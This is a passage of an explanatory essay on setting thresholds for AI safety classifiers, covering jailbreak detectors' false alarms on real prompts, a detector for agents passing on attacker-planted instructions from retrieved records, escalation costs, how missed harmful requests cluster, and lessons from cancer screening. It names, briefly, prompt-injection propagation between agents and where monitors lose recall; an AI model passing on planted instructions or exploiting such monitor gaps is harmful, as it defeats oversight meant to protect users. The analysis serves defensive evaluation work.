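Elkan's formula assumes that the proportions of harmful and harmless requests can change, but that each kind of request looks the same as before. *Available Guardrails* (2026) shows how much this assumption matters for classifiers that answer only when they are confident enough. When the share of out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, the share of accepted answers that were right fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting for the new proportions restored it to 93.5%, though the classifier then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the relation between inputs and correct labels changed instead, reweighting couldn't help and the owner needed fresh labels. Monitoring was also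 slow to detect this kind of change. With 2,000 checks, it detected a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time.

False-alarm caps have the same weakness. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for jailbreak detectors so that 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions would raise an alarm. On prompts from real users, one detector's false-alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model it monitored. On WildChat, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%. Setting the threshold on real prompts brought false alarms back to about 5% but reduced recall. With Llama-2, the same detector's average recall across twelve types of attack dropped from 96.5% to 57.0%. The original 96.5% had depended on a false-alarm rate almost five times the stated limit.

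*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) reports an even cleaner calibration result that did not hold on new data. Its detector, DonkeyRail, scores how closely an AI agent's reply resembles the records the agent retrieved, because a close match may mean the agent is passing on an instruction planted by an attacker. Xiao set the threshold using 192 harmless replies from each of two agent models, and the detector flagged none of them. On new harmless replies with different request templates and record formats, it flagged 15 of 192 (7.81%) from one model and 69 of 192 (35.94%) from the other.

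Raising the threshold had also cut DonkeyRail's correct detections from 11 at the default setting to one, out of 19 replies that passed the planted instruction on to later agents. All 19 came from the first model, because the second never passed the instruction on. This is a small test of a crude detector, and text overlap is a poor sign of harm. At the default setting, 68 of the 70 false alarms on the first model's replies came from tasks that asked for quotation or reuse of a template. But the test shows that an owner can give up nearly all of a classifier's recall for a low false-alarm rate that doesn't last.

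The ranking of cases often does carry over to new domains. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built a probe to detect text that breaks written rules, and it still ranked cases better than chance in most unseen domains. But when they carried a fixed threshold across domains, the false-alarm rate at 95% recall rose to between 77% and 94%. They advise owners to reset the threshold for each domain.

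### A third choice between flagging and passing

A classifier can abstain instead of deciding a case, and Chow worked out when it should do so in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In the version with costs, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* restates, the classifier should abstain when its best decision has a higher expected cost than abstaining. For a safety classifier, abstaining means escalating the request to a person or a better classifier.

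Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 99 and a second check costs 0.1, and let p be the probability that a request is harmful. If the second check is never wrong, passing a request without it makes sense only when 99p is below 0.1, and refusing without it only when 1 − p is below 0.1. Real checks make mistakes, and *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) adds the expected cost of those mistakes to the cost of using the second check. The last row of the table is for a second check that misses 10% of harmful requests and refuses 5% of harmless ones.

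| | Pass if p is | Escalate if p is | Refuse if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second check | below 1% | never | 1% or more |
| Perfect second check | below 0.1% | 0.1% to 90% | above 90% |
| Imperfect second check | below 0.17% | 0.17% to 7.8% | above 7.8% |

With either check, the first classifier should flag at a much lower probability than it would alone, and the system still refuses fewer requests outright. Anthropic's two-stage classifier takes advantage of this. The calculation for the last row assumes that the second check's mistakes are unrelated to the first classifier's scores. Two classifiers trained on similar data may well make mistakes on the same requests, and the second check would then help less than its overall error rates suggest.

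Falling back to a weaker model does less harm to a harmless user than refusing. If a false alarm does 0.2 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold falls from 1% to 0.2%. But a weaker model may also help a harmful user. If its answer does 90 of the 99 units of harm, flagging prevents only 9, and the threshold rises to 2.2%, above the 1% for refusal. Fallback justifies a stricter classifier only when the weaker model is much less dangerous than the stronger one.

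Escalating the cases a classifier is least sure about depends on how well its confidence predicts its mistakes. When Hu escalated the least confident half, the error rate on the remaining items fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B. OLMo-2-7B still got 24.7% of the remaining items wrong because its confidence was a poor guide to its mistakes.

When misses are worse than false alarms, it is better to escalate the cases nearest the cost-based threshold than the least certain ones. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) tested this on content moderation. Escalating the comments whose calibrated probability was nearest 0.5 gave a cost score of 0.554, slightly worse than the 0.546 from picking comments at random. Escalating those nearest the cost-based threshold lowered the score to 0.504. The uncalibrated scores did just as well by coincidence, because a raw score of 0.5 corresponded to a human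 probability of 0.24, close to that threshold.

Better targeting can reduce errors and save money. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) trained a second model to predict when a moderation model needed human help. On one public dataset, this cut the expected cost by 36% for one moderation model and 41% for another, mostly by sending fewer cases to people.

Severity also affects escalation. If a miss is as bad as 990,000 false alarms, and a perfect check is a tenth as bad as one false alarm, the check is worth running whenever the probability of harm is above about one in ten million. No classifier can estimate a probability that small, so in practice the owner has to check every request that touches on the subject, much as OpenAI does when its first classifier picks out conversations by topic.

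## Telling concentrated from diffuse misses

Whether newly missed cases are concentrated or diffuse depends on how an owner groups harmful requests. The owner can group them by kind of harm (weapons, fraud, self-harm), by wording (plain questions, fiction, foreign languages), by severity or by sender.

Concentrated misses can look diffuse when they are checked against the wrong attributes. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, an AI model reading mammograms was more likely to miss architectural distortion, where the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, even after the analysis adjusted for race, age and breast density. But its misses had no significant link to race or density, so anyone who checked only those two would have called them diffuse. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models that predict students' answers abstained on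 roughly the least certain 20% of cases. The abstention rate was 19 to 22% for each gender, but it was 15 to 18% for students in Years 5 to 8 and 22 to 29% for those in Years 9 to 11.

### Measures of concentration

Suppose the owner in the million-request example raises the threshold, and the classifier misses 50 more requests, five from each of ten equally common kinds of harm. The misses are perfectly diffuse by kind of harm. The table sorts the same 50 by wording.

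| Wording | Harmful requests | Newly missed | Lift | Old recall | New recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 100 (10%) | 25 (50%) | 5 | 95% | 70% |
| Foreign language | 100 (10%) | 10 (20%) | 2 | 95% | 85% |
| Professional pretext | 200 (20%) | 5 (10%) | 0.5 | 95% | 92.5% |
| Plain question | 600 (60%) | 10 (20%) | 0.33 | 95% | 93.3% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 95% | 90% |

Lift compares a group's share of the misses with its size:

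lift = (group's share of newly missed cases) / (group's share of all harmful cases)

Requests worded as fiction make up 10% of the harmful requests but 50% of the newly missed ones, so their lift (the second share divided by the first) is 5. If the misses were diffuse, every group would have a lift of about 1.

Lift is a ratio, so the owner also needs to know how far recall fell in the worst-hit group, which here is fiction, with a fall of 25 points. If the owner has only raised the threshold, a group's lift equals its fall in recall divided by the overall fall (25 / 5). If overall recall had fallen by only 0.1 points, a lift of 5 would mean the group's recall fell by half a point, which matters little unless the requests are very dangerous. After retraining, the owner should count each group's newly missed cases instead of relying on its recall.

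The Lorenz curve covers all the groups at once. *More Places than Crimes* (Bernasco and Steenbeek, 2016) recommends it for measuring how crime clusters at places. For a classifier, the owner can rank the groups from highest lift to lowest and plot the running share of newly missed cases against the running share of harmful cases. In the example, 10% of the harmful requests account for 50% of the misses, 20% for 70%, and 40% for 80%. Diffuse misses would give a straight diagonal. The Gini coefficient is the area between the curve and the diagonal, divided by the whole area above the diagonal. It is 0.55 when the requests are grouped by wording and 0 when they are grouped by kind of harm.

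Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares. It ignores how large each group is, so it is a fair guide only when the groups are about the same size. For the newly missed requests it is 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.34, and for all harmful requests it is 0.42. By this index the misses are less concentrated than harmful requests in general, even though recall for fiction fell by 25 points.

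None of these measures accounts for severity unless the owner weights the cases. Suppose each newly missed foreign-language request causes ten units of expected harm and every other new miss causes one. Foreign-language requests then account for 100 of the 140 units of added residual risk, even though fiction accounts for the most misses. The owner can calculate lift from units of harm or from counts, but either way it describes the traffic before users react to the change.

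### What chance alone would produce

Under the natural null model, groups make no difference, and every harmful case that the old classifier flagged is equally likely to be released. Only flagged cases count because only those can be newly missed. In the example, counting all harmful cases would give the same expected split across groups, because old recall was 95% in every group.

Even under the null model, 50 misses would rarely split equally across ten kinds of harm. About one time in five, at least one kind would have ten or more misses, a lift of at least 2, so a lift of 2 in the worst of ten groups is weak evidence of concentration. But the probability that 25 of the 50 would fall under fiction by chance is less than one in a billion.

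Chance patterns are more misleading when the owner splits requests into many small groups, such as one for each sender. If 1,000 accounts each send one harmful request and the new classifier misses 50 of them, 5% of accounts have all the misses and the Gini coefficient is 0.95, even though no account has more than one miss. Bernasco and Steenbeek give a smaller example, in which ten crimes spread evenly over ten places have a Gini coefficient of 0. Removing half the crimes at random raises the coefficient to 0.50.

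They correct for this by comparing the data with the most even spread that the number of crimes allows. Random scatter is less even than that, so a classifier's owner would do better to simulate the null model by shuffling the "newly missed" labels thousands of times among the harmful requests that the old classifier flagged, and counting how often the highest lift is at least as large as the real one. If McNemar's test shows that overall recall fell, this permutation test can show whether some groups lost more than their share.

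Diffuse misses are not a goal in themselves. An owner could match the null model by releasing flagged requests at random, but sparing the same 14,985 harmless requests this way would mean releasing three quarters of all flagged requests, including about 712 harmful ones instead of 50. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) uses random noise as a baseline for this reason. A score that treats groups more evenly is of little use if adding noise to the old score would treat them just as evenly with no more errors.

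### Why one threshold affects groups unequally

Misses are likely to cluster somewhat whenever an owner raises a threshold. The distribution of a group's scores determines how many of its harmful requests fall between the old and new thresholds. Sahoo and colleagues prove that a single threshold treats groups equally at every setting only if scores are statistically independent of the group. A guard model's scores are unlikely to meet that condition, because the words that mark a request as fiction or as a question about poisons also affect its score.

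Suppose the scores of harmful requests in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the owner raises the threshold by 0.5. In a group whose average score was 3 above the old threshold, recall falls from 99.9% to 99.4%. In a group whose average was 1 above, it falls from 84% to 69%. In a group whose average was 2 below, it falls only from 2.3% to 0.6%, because the old classifier already missed nearly everything. The newly missed cases come mostly from groups near the threshold, so a low lift doesn't mean a group is well protected.

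Researchers who study discrimination call this infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) describes how police can search everyone above the same level of suspicion and still find contraband at different rates in two groups. Guilty and innocent people may be easier to tell apart in one group, or people in the other may be better at concealment. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) concludes that such differences in error rates reflect the groups' risk distributions more than the quality of the decisions. Likewise, an owner who finds that a classifier misses one kind of harm more often than another can't assume that it applies a laxer standard to that harm.

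*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested models that answer only when their confidence reaches a threshold, a method called selective classification. It used five datasets, including one of online comments labelled for toxicity, and grouped cases by the correct label and by a feature that could mislead the model, such as whether a comment mentioned Christianity. As the models abstained more, average accuracy on the cases they answered rose in all five datasets. Accuracy in the worst group fell in one, a set of photos labelled by hair colour, and moved both up and down in three, including the toxicity comments. In the fifth, which has pairs of sentences, worst-group accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half the cases, while accuracy in the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

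Jones and colleagues also compared the models with a null model they devised. At each threshold, the null model keeps the same numbers of right and wrong answers as the real model, but they are picked at random, regardless of group. The real models did substantially worse than the null model on the worst group.

The reason lies in how confidence is distributed within each group. Jones and colleagues define the margin as the model's confidence, made negative if its answer is wrong. Raising the threshold removes the cases with margins near zero first. The worst groups had unusually many confident errors, which remain as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues prove that, for symmetric distributions such as the bell curve, a group's accuracy rises with the threshold if it starts above 50% and falls if it starts below. They also prove that if two groups' margins follow the same bell curve,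 with one shifted towards errors, the worse group never does better than under the random null model.

A narrower spread of margins in the worse group could offset this, so its average accuracy alone doesn't determine the result. Jones and colleagues largely closed the gaps by training models to minimise the loss in the worst group, but this method requires group labels for the training data.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about safety classifiers, because abstaining is not the same as passing a request. The effect also varied by dataset when Sahoo and colleagues tested image models. On bird photos with misleading backgrounds, the worst group's error rate was clearly above the random null model in five of six comparisons. On a second dataset, with 60 kinds of object in six settings, it was not clearly above the null model for either of the two main scores they compared. One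 of these scores had much smaller gaps between groups than the other on the bird photos, but it raised the error rate in the worst setting of the second dataset by 5.4 to 6.6 points.

Rare groups are especially exposed to misses because models tend to be less confident about inputs they have seldom seen. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a confidence threshold therefore abstains most often on the smallest subgroups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) makes a similar point about under-represented groups. If a guard model gives middling scores to kinds of harm that were rare in its training data, raising the threshold will release more of that harmful content.

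### Groups that nobody has named

An owner can calculate lift only for groups that someone has defined, so it can miss failures in other groups. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) show that a model can do well on a label such as "lung cancer" while failing on one of the distinct kinds of tumour it covers. They call such unrecognised subsets hidden stratification.

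One model found 98.1% of hip fractures on X-rays but only 90.0% of subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the total and about a third of the misses, or about five times their share of all fractures. That ratio is based on only about four subtle fractures among twelve misses.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested another model, built to detect collapsed lungs, by measuring the probability that it scored an image with a collapsed lung above one without. The probability was 0.94 for patients who had a chest drain and 0.77 for those who did not. A drain is the usual treatment, so the model did worse on untreated patients, whose lives were most at risk. This gap was not visible in the overall figure of 0.87 because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains.

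"Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging" traces these failures to rare subsets, poor labels, subtle signs and misleading cues, such as the chest drain visible in X-rays of patients already treated for a collapsed lung. All four could affect safety classifiers. For instance, a guard model might learn to recognise requests for weapons by their crude language and do worst on careful requests from people with some expertise.

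Finer categories help show whether misses are concentrated or diffuse. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model whose narrow subcategories of harm let its developers see where it fails. But categories reveal only the kinds of failure that someone thought of. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes this point about medical imaging, where important failures don't always match the information that hospitals record.

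Slice-discovery methods automatically search for weak groups, meaning groups of inputs on which a model performs poorly. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar inputs close together. It then looks for clusters whose members have similar content and similar errors, and picks a phrase to describe each cluster. In 1,235 tests where the weak group was already known, Domino found it 36% of the time, compared with less than a quarter for earlier methods. After loosening a classifier, its owner could use this method to look for weak groups by treating the newly missed cases as the errors.

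The clusters can also be misleading. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 students clusters from two such methods, along with random samples of errors. The students wrote down where they thought an image model was weak. The researchers then tested 136 of these guesses on further images and counted a guess as correct if the model was at least 20 points less accurate on images that fit it. Of the guesses based on Domino's clusters, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for the other method and 35% for random errors.

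A cluster that looked coherent was no more likely to lead to a correct guess. When at least 15 of the 20 images shown fitted the student's description, 60% of guesses were correct, compared with 61% of all guesses from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods pick out errors from a group even when the model does well on the rest of it. An owner who sees a cluster of newly missed requests about locksmithing should test other harmful requests about locksmithing before concluding that the classifier is weak on that topic.

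*GH-ESD* (2025) proposes a related check of whether errors become more common as cases fit the description more closely. If they do, the description probably captures a real weakness.

Slice discovery can also miss groups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that networks learn to ignore features irrelevant to their task, so clustering a model's own embeddings may not separate cases by those features. An owner could use embeddings from a different model instead.

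A small number of human labels can guide the search for some groups. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to recognise groups of comments in a toxicity dataset and asked for human labels only where it was least certain. A few hundred labels were enough for comments that mentioned women or Christians. The classifier's recognition of groups defined by readers' reactions, such as sadness, improved little with fewer than 1,000 labels. Their best result for comments that readers disagreed with was 85.8% accuracy from 250 labels out of 12,504. This suggests that an owner would find misses that share vocabulary sooner than those that share only intent.

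### How many requests to label

An owner who labels only the requests on which the two classifiers disagree may still have thousands to read. In the example, labelling a random 3,000 of the 15,035 released requests would find about ten of the 50 harmful ones. If five of those ten were fiction, the 95% confidence interval for fiction's share of all newly missed requests would run from 19% to 81%, and fiction's lift could be from about 2 to 8.

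Calculating lift also requires each group's share of all harmful requests. The 5,895 requests that both classifiers flag are a good place to estimate this share, because 900 of them are harmful and labeling 1,000 of them would turn up about 153 harmful ones. The estimate leaves out harmful requests that both classifiers pass, a problem known in medicine as verification bias, but these are only 2 to 5% of the harmful requests in the examples so far.

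Sampling more heavily where harmful requests are likely finds more of them with the same number of labels. Suppose a keyword search finds 500 released requests worded as fiction, including 25 of the 50 harmful ones. If the owner labels all 500 and spends the other 2,500 labels on a random sample of the rest, the number of harmful requests found rises from about 10 to about 29. Each harmful request in the random sample represents about 5.8 harmful requests, so the owner has to weight it by that number when estimating totals.

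If the owner doesn't know which groups to suspect, a second guard model can rank the released requests. The old classifier's scores may be less useful because these requests all scored between 0.5 and 0.7. Suppose the tenth of requests that the second model scores highest contains 30 of the 50 harmful ones. Labelling that tenth and using the remaining labels on a random sample of the other nine tenths would find about 32. The random sample is essential because only it can find harmful requests that both models underrate. Each harmful request found in that sample represents about nine, so the estimated total is still rough.

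Another option is to run both classifiers on a prepared set of harmful requests, with enough examples of each kind. Many such sets are too small. If a classifier misses none of 20 requests of one kind, its true miss rate for that kind could still be almost 14%. At that rate, it would catch all 20 about 5% of the time. In general, the 95% upper limit after n requests with no misses is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

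*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons 3/n as a shortcut for this limit when n is above 30. An owner needs 59 requests without a miss to show that the miss rate for one kind of harm is below 5%, or 590 in total for ten kinds. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 for each kind.

### Label errors and chance findings

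Harmful requests are so rare among those released that even a low rate of labelling error can produce false cases that outnumber them. If labellers wrongly mark 1% of the harmless requests in the band as harmful, they add 150 false cases to the 50 real ones. The false cases would probably cluster in subjects that confuse the labellers, such as violent fiction, and make the misses look concentrated there. Reading the requests labelled harmful a second time takes little work, because a random sample of 3,000 would contain only about 40 of them, about 30 of which would be mistakes.

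The opposite error, marking a harmful request harmless, is harder to correct because nobody rereads the thousands of requests with that label. Its rate can also vary between groups. In one X-ray dataset that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, the original labels marked 92% of images with fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease. If labellers and the classifier both overlook the same subtle requests, the owner will underestimate that group's lift.

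It also matters whether the label describes the request or the whole exchange. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, only 8.5% of the prompts drew a harmful response from any of the seven models, and only 3.5% of those prompts drew one from all seven. Newly missed requests may therefore cluster differently from harmful exchanges, and the pattern of harmful exchanges may change when the owner replaces the main model.

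An owner who tests enough groups will find some that look weak only by chance. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the probability of at least one false finding is 64%. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) warns that this is a particular danger with small samples, which produce many small groups.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of findings that are false. The owner chooses a tolerated share, q, and sorts the m groups by p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme under the null model), smallest first. The owner then finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and reports the first k groups. With 20 groups and q at 10%, a single finding must have a p-value of at most 0.5%, while five findings can have p-values up to 2.5%.

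*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) adds a second check, reporting only patterns that are found in one part of the data and reappear in the rest with a difference of at least 10 points. When the errors were shuffled, so that any pattern was false, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure alone reported at least one pattern in 4.6 to 6.6% of trials. Adding the second check reduced this to between 1.4 and 1.6%.

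Real differences are also easy to miss in small samples. Repantis and colleagues simulated their screening method with 80 cases for the search and 80 for the check. The method confirmed a real 15-point difference in error rates in less than 9% of trials. A difference had to reach about 36 points before the method confirmed it in 80% of trials. An owner with a test set that size could easily overlook the 25-point fall in recall for fiction.

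## What medical screening misses when it recalls fewer people

The owner of a safety classifier seldom learns what its newly missed requests led to. Cancer screening has better data on missed cases, because researchers have followed screened people for years and found many of the cancers that a test recalling fewer people would miss. In prostate and lung screening, most of these cancers are probably less dangerous, but the share that are dangerous depends heavily on the original threshold.

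Doctors use "sensitivity" for the share of cancers that a test flags, which is the same measure as a classifier's recall. In breast screening, "recall" means calling a woman back for more tests, so that is a "call-back" below.

### Prostate cancer at every cut-off

Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is a blood protein that tends to rise with prostate cancer, though harmless conditions can raise it too. For years, doctors took tissue samples (biopsies) mainly from men whose PSA was above 4.0 nanograms per millilitre, so they rarely found cancers in men below that level. The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial could find these cancers because, after seven years, its doctors recommended a biopsy to every man not already diagnosed with cancer, whatever his PSA.

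*Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level* (Thompson, Ankerst and colleagues, 2005) measured sensitivity at a range of cut-offs in the trial's placebo group. Of 8,575 men, 5,587 had a biopsy, and 1,225 of those had cancer. Pathologists grade these tumours by Gleason score, where 6 or less is low-grade and 10 is the most aggressive. Of the tumours graded, 57 (4.7%) scored 8 or more.

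The table shows what each rise in the cut-off would have done. The counts are approximate because they come from published percentages. A lift above 1 means aggressive tumours are over-represented among the newly missed cancers.

| Rise in cut-off | False alarms avoided | Cancers newly missed | Of these, Gleason 8 or more | Lift for Gleason 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 2.1 | 1,470 | 378 | 5 | 0.3 |
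| 2.1 to 3.1 | 620 | 250 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 3.1 to 4.1 | 310 | 143 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 4.1 to 6.1 | 205 | 195 | 14 | 1.5 |
| 6.1 to 10.1 | 50 | 45 | 12 | 5.7 |

PSA is better at detecting aggressive tumours than mild ones. A man with a Gleason score of 8 or more had a higher PSA than a man without such a tumour in about 83% of comparisons. The figure for cancer of any grade was 68%. At the first step in the table, a higher cut-off mostly misses mild disease, and doctors would avoid nearly 300 false alarms for each aggressive tumour missed. By the last step, they would avoid about four.

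As the cut-off for recall rises, the number of aggressive tumours missed grows fastest when the cut-off reaches the middle of their scores, as it would for any group. By then, screening already misses many of the mild tumours.

Raising the cut-off from 2.1 to 4.1 in one step would miss another 393 cancers, about 20 of them aggressive. Aggressive tumours would make up 5.1% of the newly missed cancers, close to their 4.7% share of all cancers, so the new misses would be almost perfectly diffuse by grade. The number of aggressive tumours missed would still rise from 8 to 28 out of 57. The individual lifts are uncertain because there are so few aggressive tumours, but the rise in lift from the top of the table to the bottom is too large to be a rounding effect.

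A broader definition of high grade, a Gleason score of 7 or more, gives a similar result below the usual cut-off. Relias Media's *Can We Reassure Elderly Men with Normal PSA Levels?* summarises results for 2,950 men in the trial whose PSA stayed at or below 4.0 for seven years. Biopsies found cancers that the usual cut-off had missed in 449 of these men. Of these cancers, 67 (14.9%) were high-grade, compared with 20.6% of all the graded cancers that Thompson and colleagues studied.

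### Cancers that would never have caused harm

Overdiagnosis means finding a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. It is common in prostate screening because many older men have small, slow-growing tumours and die of something else. In an online response to The BMJ's *Study highlights insensitivity of PSA screening* (2005), one reader argued that counting such tumours as misses is a mistake. The reader estimated from autopsies that at least 30% of men over 50 have prostate cancer, and judged at least half of these cancers insignificant.

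Missing a prostate cancer with a low tumour score can leave the patient better off, because treatment can damage sexual, urinary and bowel function. *Beyond PSA* (Al Barajraji, Coscarella and colleagues, 2025) cites a registry in which at least 92% of men with the lowest tumour scores had surgery, radiation or hormone treatment, although only 2.8% of such men died of the cancer within ten years. A looser cut-off that misses 378 cancers may therefore do much less harm than it appears to.

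But nobody can tell which cancers are overdiagnosed. The same reader pointed out that even a high-grade tumour is overdiagnosed if the man would have died of something else first. Grade is a rough guide to harm, and doctors learn it only after a biopsy.

### One cut-off, three sensitivities

In the prevention trial, a PSA above 4.0 flagged 20.5% of cancers. *Sojourn-time-corrected receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC) for prostate specific antigen (PSA) test* reports a sensitivity of 86.3% for almost the same cut-off in a Finnish screening trial. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the diagnostic accuracy of prostate-specific antigen (PSA)* gives a pooled sensitivity of 93% for patients who already had symptoms.

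Much of the gap between the first two figures comes from how the researchers found the misses. The Finnish figure counts interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after one screening and before the next. Screening found 584 cancers, and another 129 surfaced before the second round. Of these 713 cancers, 615 were in men with a PSA of 4 or more. Nobody routinely took biopsies from men with a low PSA, so a small tumour that caused no trouble between rounds did not count as a miss. The prevention trial counted every tumour that a biopsy found, and gave the many that would never have mattered the same weight as deadly ones.

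Verification bias is the error that arises when doctors check some test results more often than others. Begg and Greenes devised a correction for it. It takes the share of checked people who turn out to have the disease, separately for positive and negative tests, and applies each share to everyone with that result:

corrected sensitivity = N₊d₊ / (N₊d₊ + N₋d₋)

Here N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of people who test positive and negative, and d₊ and d₋ are the shares of checked people in each group who have the disease.

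Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 men test positive. Doctors biopsy 800 of them and find 200 cancers. They also biopsy 90 of the 9,000 men who test negative and find 9. Among the men biopsied, the test caught 200 of 209 cancers, a sensitivity of 96%. The correction estimates 250 cancers among all the positives and 900 among all the negatives, which gives a sensitivity of 22%. This estimate is imprecise because each cancer found among the negatives represents 100 in the full group. Allowing for chance in the 90 biopsies of men who tested negative, and nothing else, the sensitivity could be from about 13% to 37%.

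The correction works only if the test result alone determines who gets checked. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, the estimates go wrong if doctors also use other information about the patient. If they chose the 90 men because of worrying symptoms, for example, 10% would be too high a cancer rate for the other 8,910. The owner of a safety classifier would make the same mistake by reviewing only the passed requests that drew a complaint and treating them as typical of all passed requests.

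The figure for patients with symptoms also reflects the spectrum effect, in which a test's accuracy changes with the mix of mild and severe cases. These patients tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. They also have more of the harmless conditions that raise PSA, and the cut-off correctly ruled out cancer in only 20% of those without it. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that studies recruiting sick and healthy people separately often choose unusually clear cases of both. For the same reason, a guard model tested on blatant requests for weapons and plain requests for recipes would look better than it is.

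The mix of mild and severe cancers in a population also affects which cancers a higher cut-off newly misses. *Effects of increasing the PSA cutoff to perform additional biomarker tests* reports cancers by PSA band in a Stockholm study. The band from 3.0 to 3.9 held 25% of the cancers but only 18% of those with a Gleason score of 8 or more, a lift of 0.7. In the prevention trial, nearly the same band had a lift of 1.5. That trial had admitted only men with a PSA of 3.0 or less, which excluded men whose tumours had already raised their PSA above that level. About half of its aggressive tumours were in men with a PSA above 4.0, compared with 76% in Stockholm. The comparison is rough because the Stockholm counts include only men whom a second test had marked as high-risk. Still, it suggests that the same change in threshold can miss mostly mild cases in one population and a disproportionate number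 of severe ones in another.

### Lung cancer under narrower rules

The National Lung Screening Trial gave current and former heavy smokers a CT scan once a year for three years. It flagged any nodule (a small spot on the lung) at least 4 mm across, and more than a quarter of people without cancer had a positive first scan. The American College of Radiology later issued stricter criteria for a positive scan, called Lung-RADS. Lung-RADS raised the minimum size to 6 mm for most nodules and 20 mm for nonsolid ones, which look like a faint haze. A nodule seen on an earlier scan also had to have grown.

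Pinsky, Gierada and colleagues (2015), in *Performance of Lung-RADS in the National Lung Screening Trial*, applied the new criteria to the old scans.

| | False-alarm rate, trial rules | False-alarm rate, Lung-RADS | Sensitivity, trial rules | Sensitivity, Lung-RADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scan | 26.6% | 12.8% | 93.5% | 84.9% |
| Later scans | 21.8% | 5.3% | 93.8% | 78.6% |

Sensitivity fell more on later scans than on first scans because of the growth rule. Pinsky told AuntMinnie (*Lung-RADS cuts false positives in CT lung screening*, 2015) that some nodules that had not grown much turned out to be cancer. He also expected later scans to make up most screening in practice, so the larger loss of sensitivity on those scans matters more.

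Lung-RADS would have newly missed 86 cancers in all and avoided roughly 11,600 false alarms, or about 135 for each cancer missed, according to a summary by Celtik and Folmsbee (2015). The 86 cancers were at similar stages to the others, and the patients' survival was not significantly different. This is weak evidence that missing them would have been harmless, because the trial had flagged these cancers under its own rules. The patients therefore had the chance of prompt treatment, and their survival can't show what a year's delay would have done.

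The researchers warned against assuming that most of these cancers were slow-growing, according to Healio's *Lung-RADS may reduce false-positives in lung cancer screening* (2015). *Definition of a positive test result in computed tomography screening* (2013), an earlier study of size limits, had the same weakness. It recommended testing limits of 7 or 8 mm prospectively because old scans could not show whether delays would change outcomes.

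One group of newly missed cancers is probably mild. *Malignancy estimation of Lung-RADS criteria for subsolid nodules on CT* examined 1,783 nonsolid and partly solid nodules that the criteria class as benign. Forty-four were cancers, 42 of them nonsolid. Surgeons removed 12 of the 44 three years or more after the first scan, which suggests slow growth, though they removed eight within a year. Nonsolid nodules are a common form of what doctors used to call bronchoalveolar carcinoma. *Pulmonary adenocarcinoma of low malignant potential defines indolent NSCLC associated with overdiagnosis* estimates overdiagnosis of that type in the trial at 79%.

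Relaxing the recall rules in Lung-RADS was more like narrowing an AI company's rules than raising a classifier's threshold, because each change exempted a recognisable kind of nodule from recall. The 20 mm limit exempted smaller hazy spots, which are often harmless, and the growth rule exempted stable nodules, which are harder to judge. A single sensitivity figure for both groups hides this difference.

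Two tests with identical sensitivity can miss different people, as can a classifier before and after retraining. *Recalibration of a Deep Learning Model for Low-Dose Computed Tomographic Images* compared models used to decide who can safely wait longer for the next scan. When a deep learning model and an older statistical model each delayed the diagnosis of ten cancers, only three of the cancers were the same. When each delayed about twice as many, 14 of the 19 cancers of known stage under the deep learning model were at stage 1 or 2, compared with 10 of 18 under the older model. At those stages, a year's delay can take away the patient's chance of a cure. The samples are too small to show which model is safer.

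Applying a new rule to old scans also doesn't show how radiologists will use it. Pinsky expected that a radiologist suspicious of a 5 mm nodule might round it up to 6 mm. *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening* reports that in practice, radiologists call between 11.4% and 19.6% of scans positive under Lung-RADS. When researchers applied the criteria to the trial's scans, 13.7% of first scans and 5.8% of later ones were positive.

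### Breast cancer and the cancers between screenings

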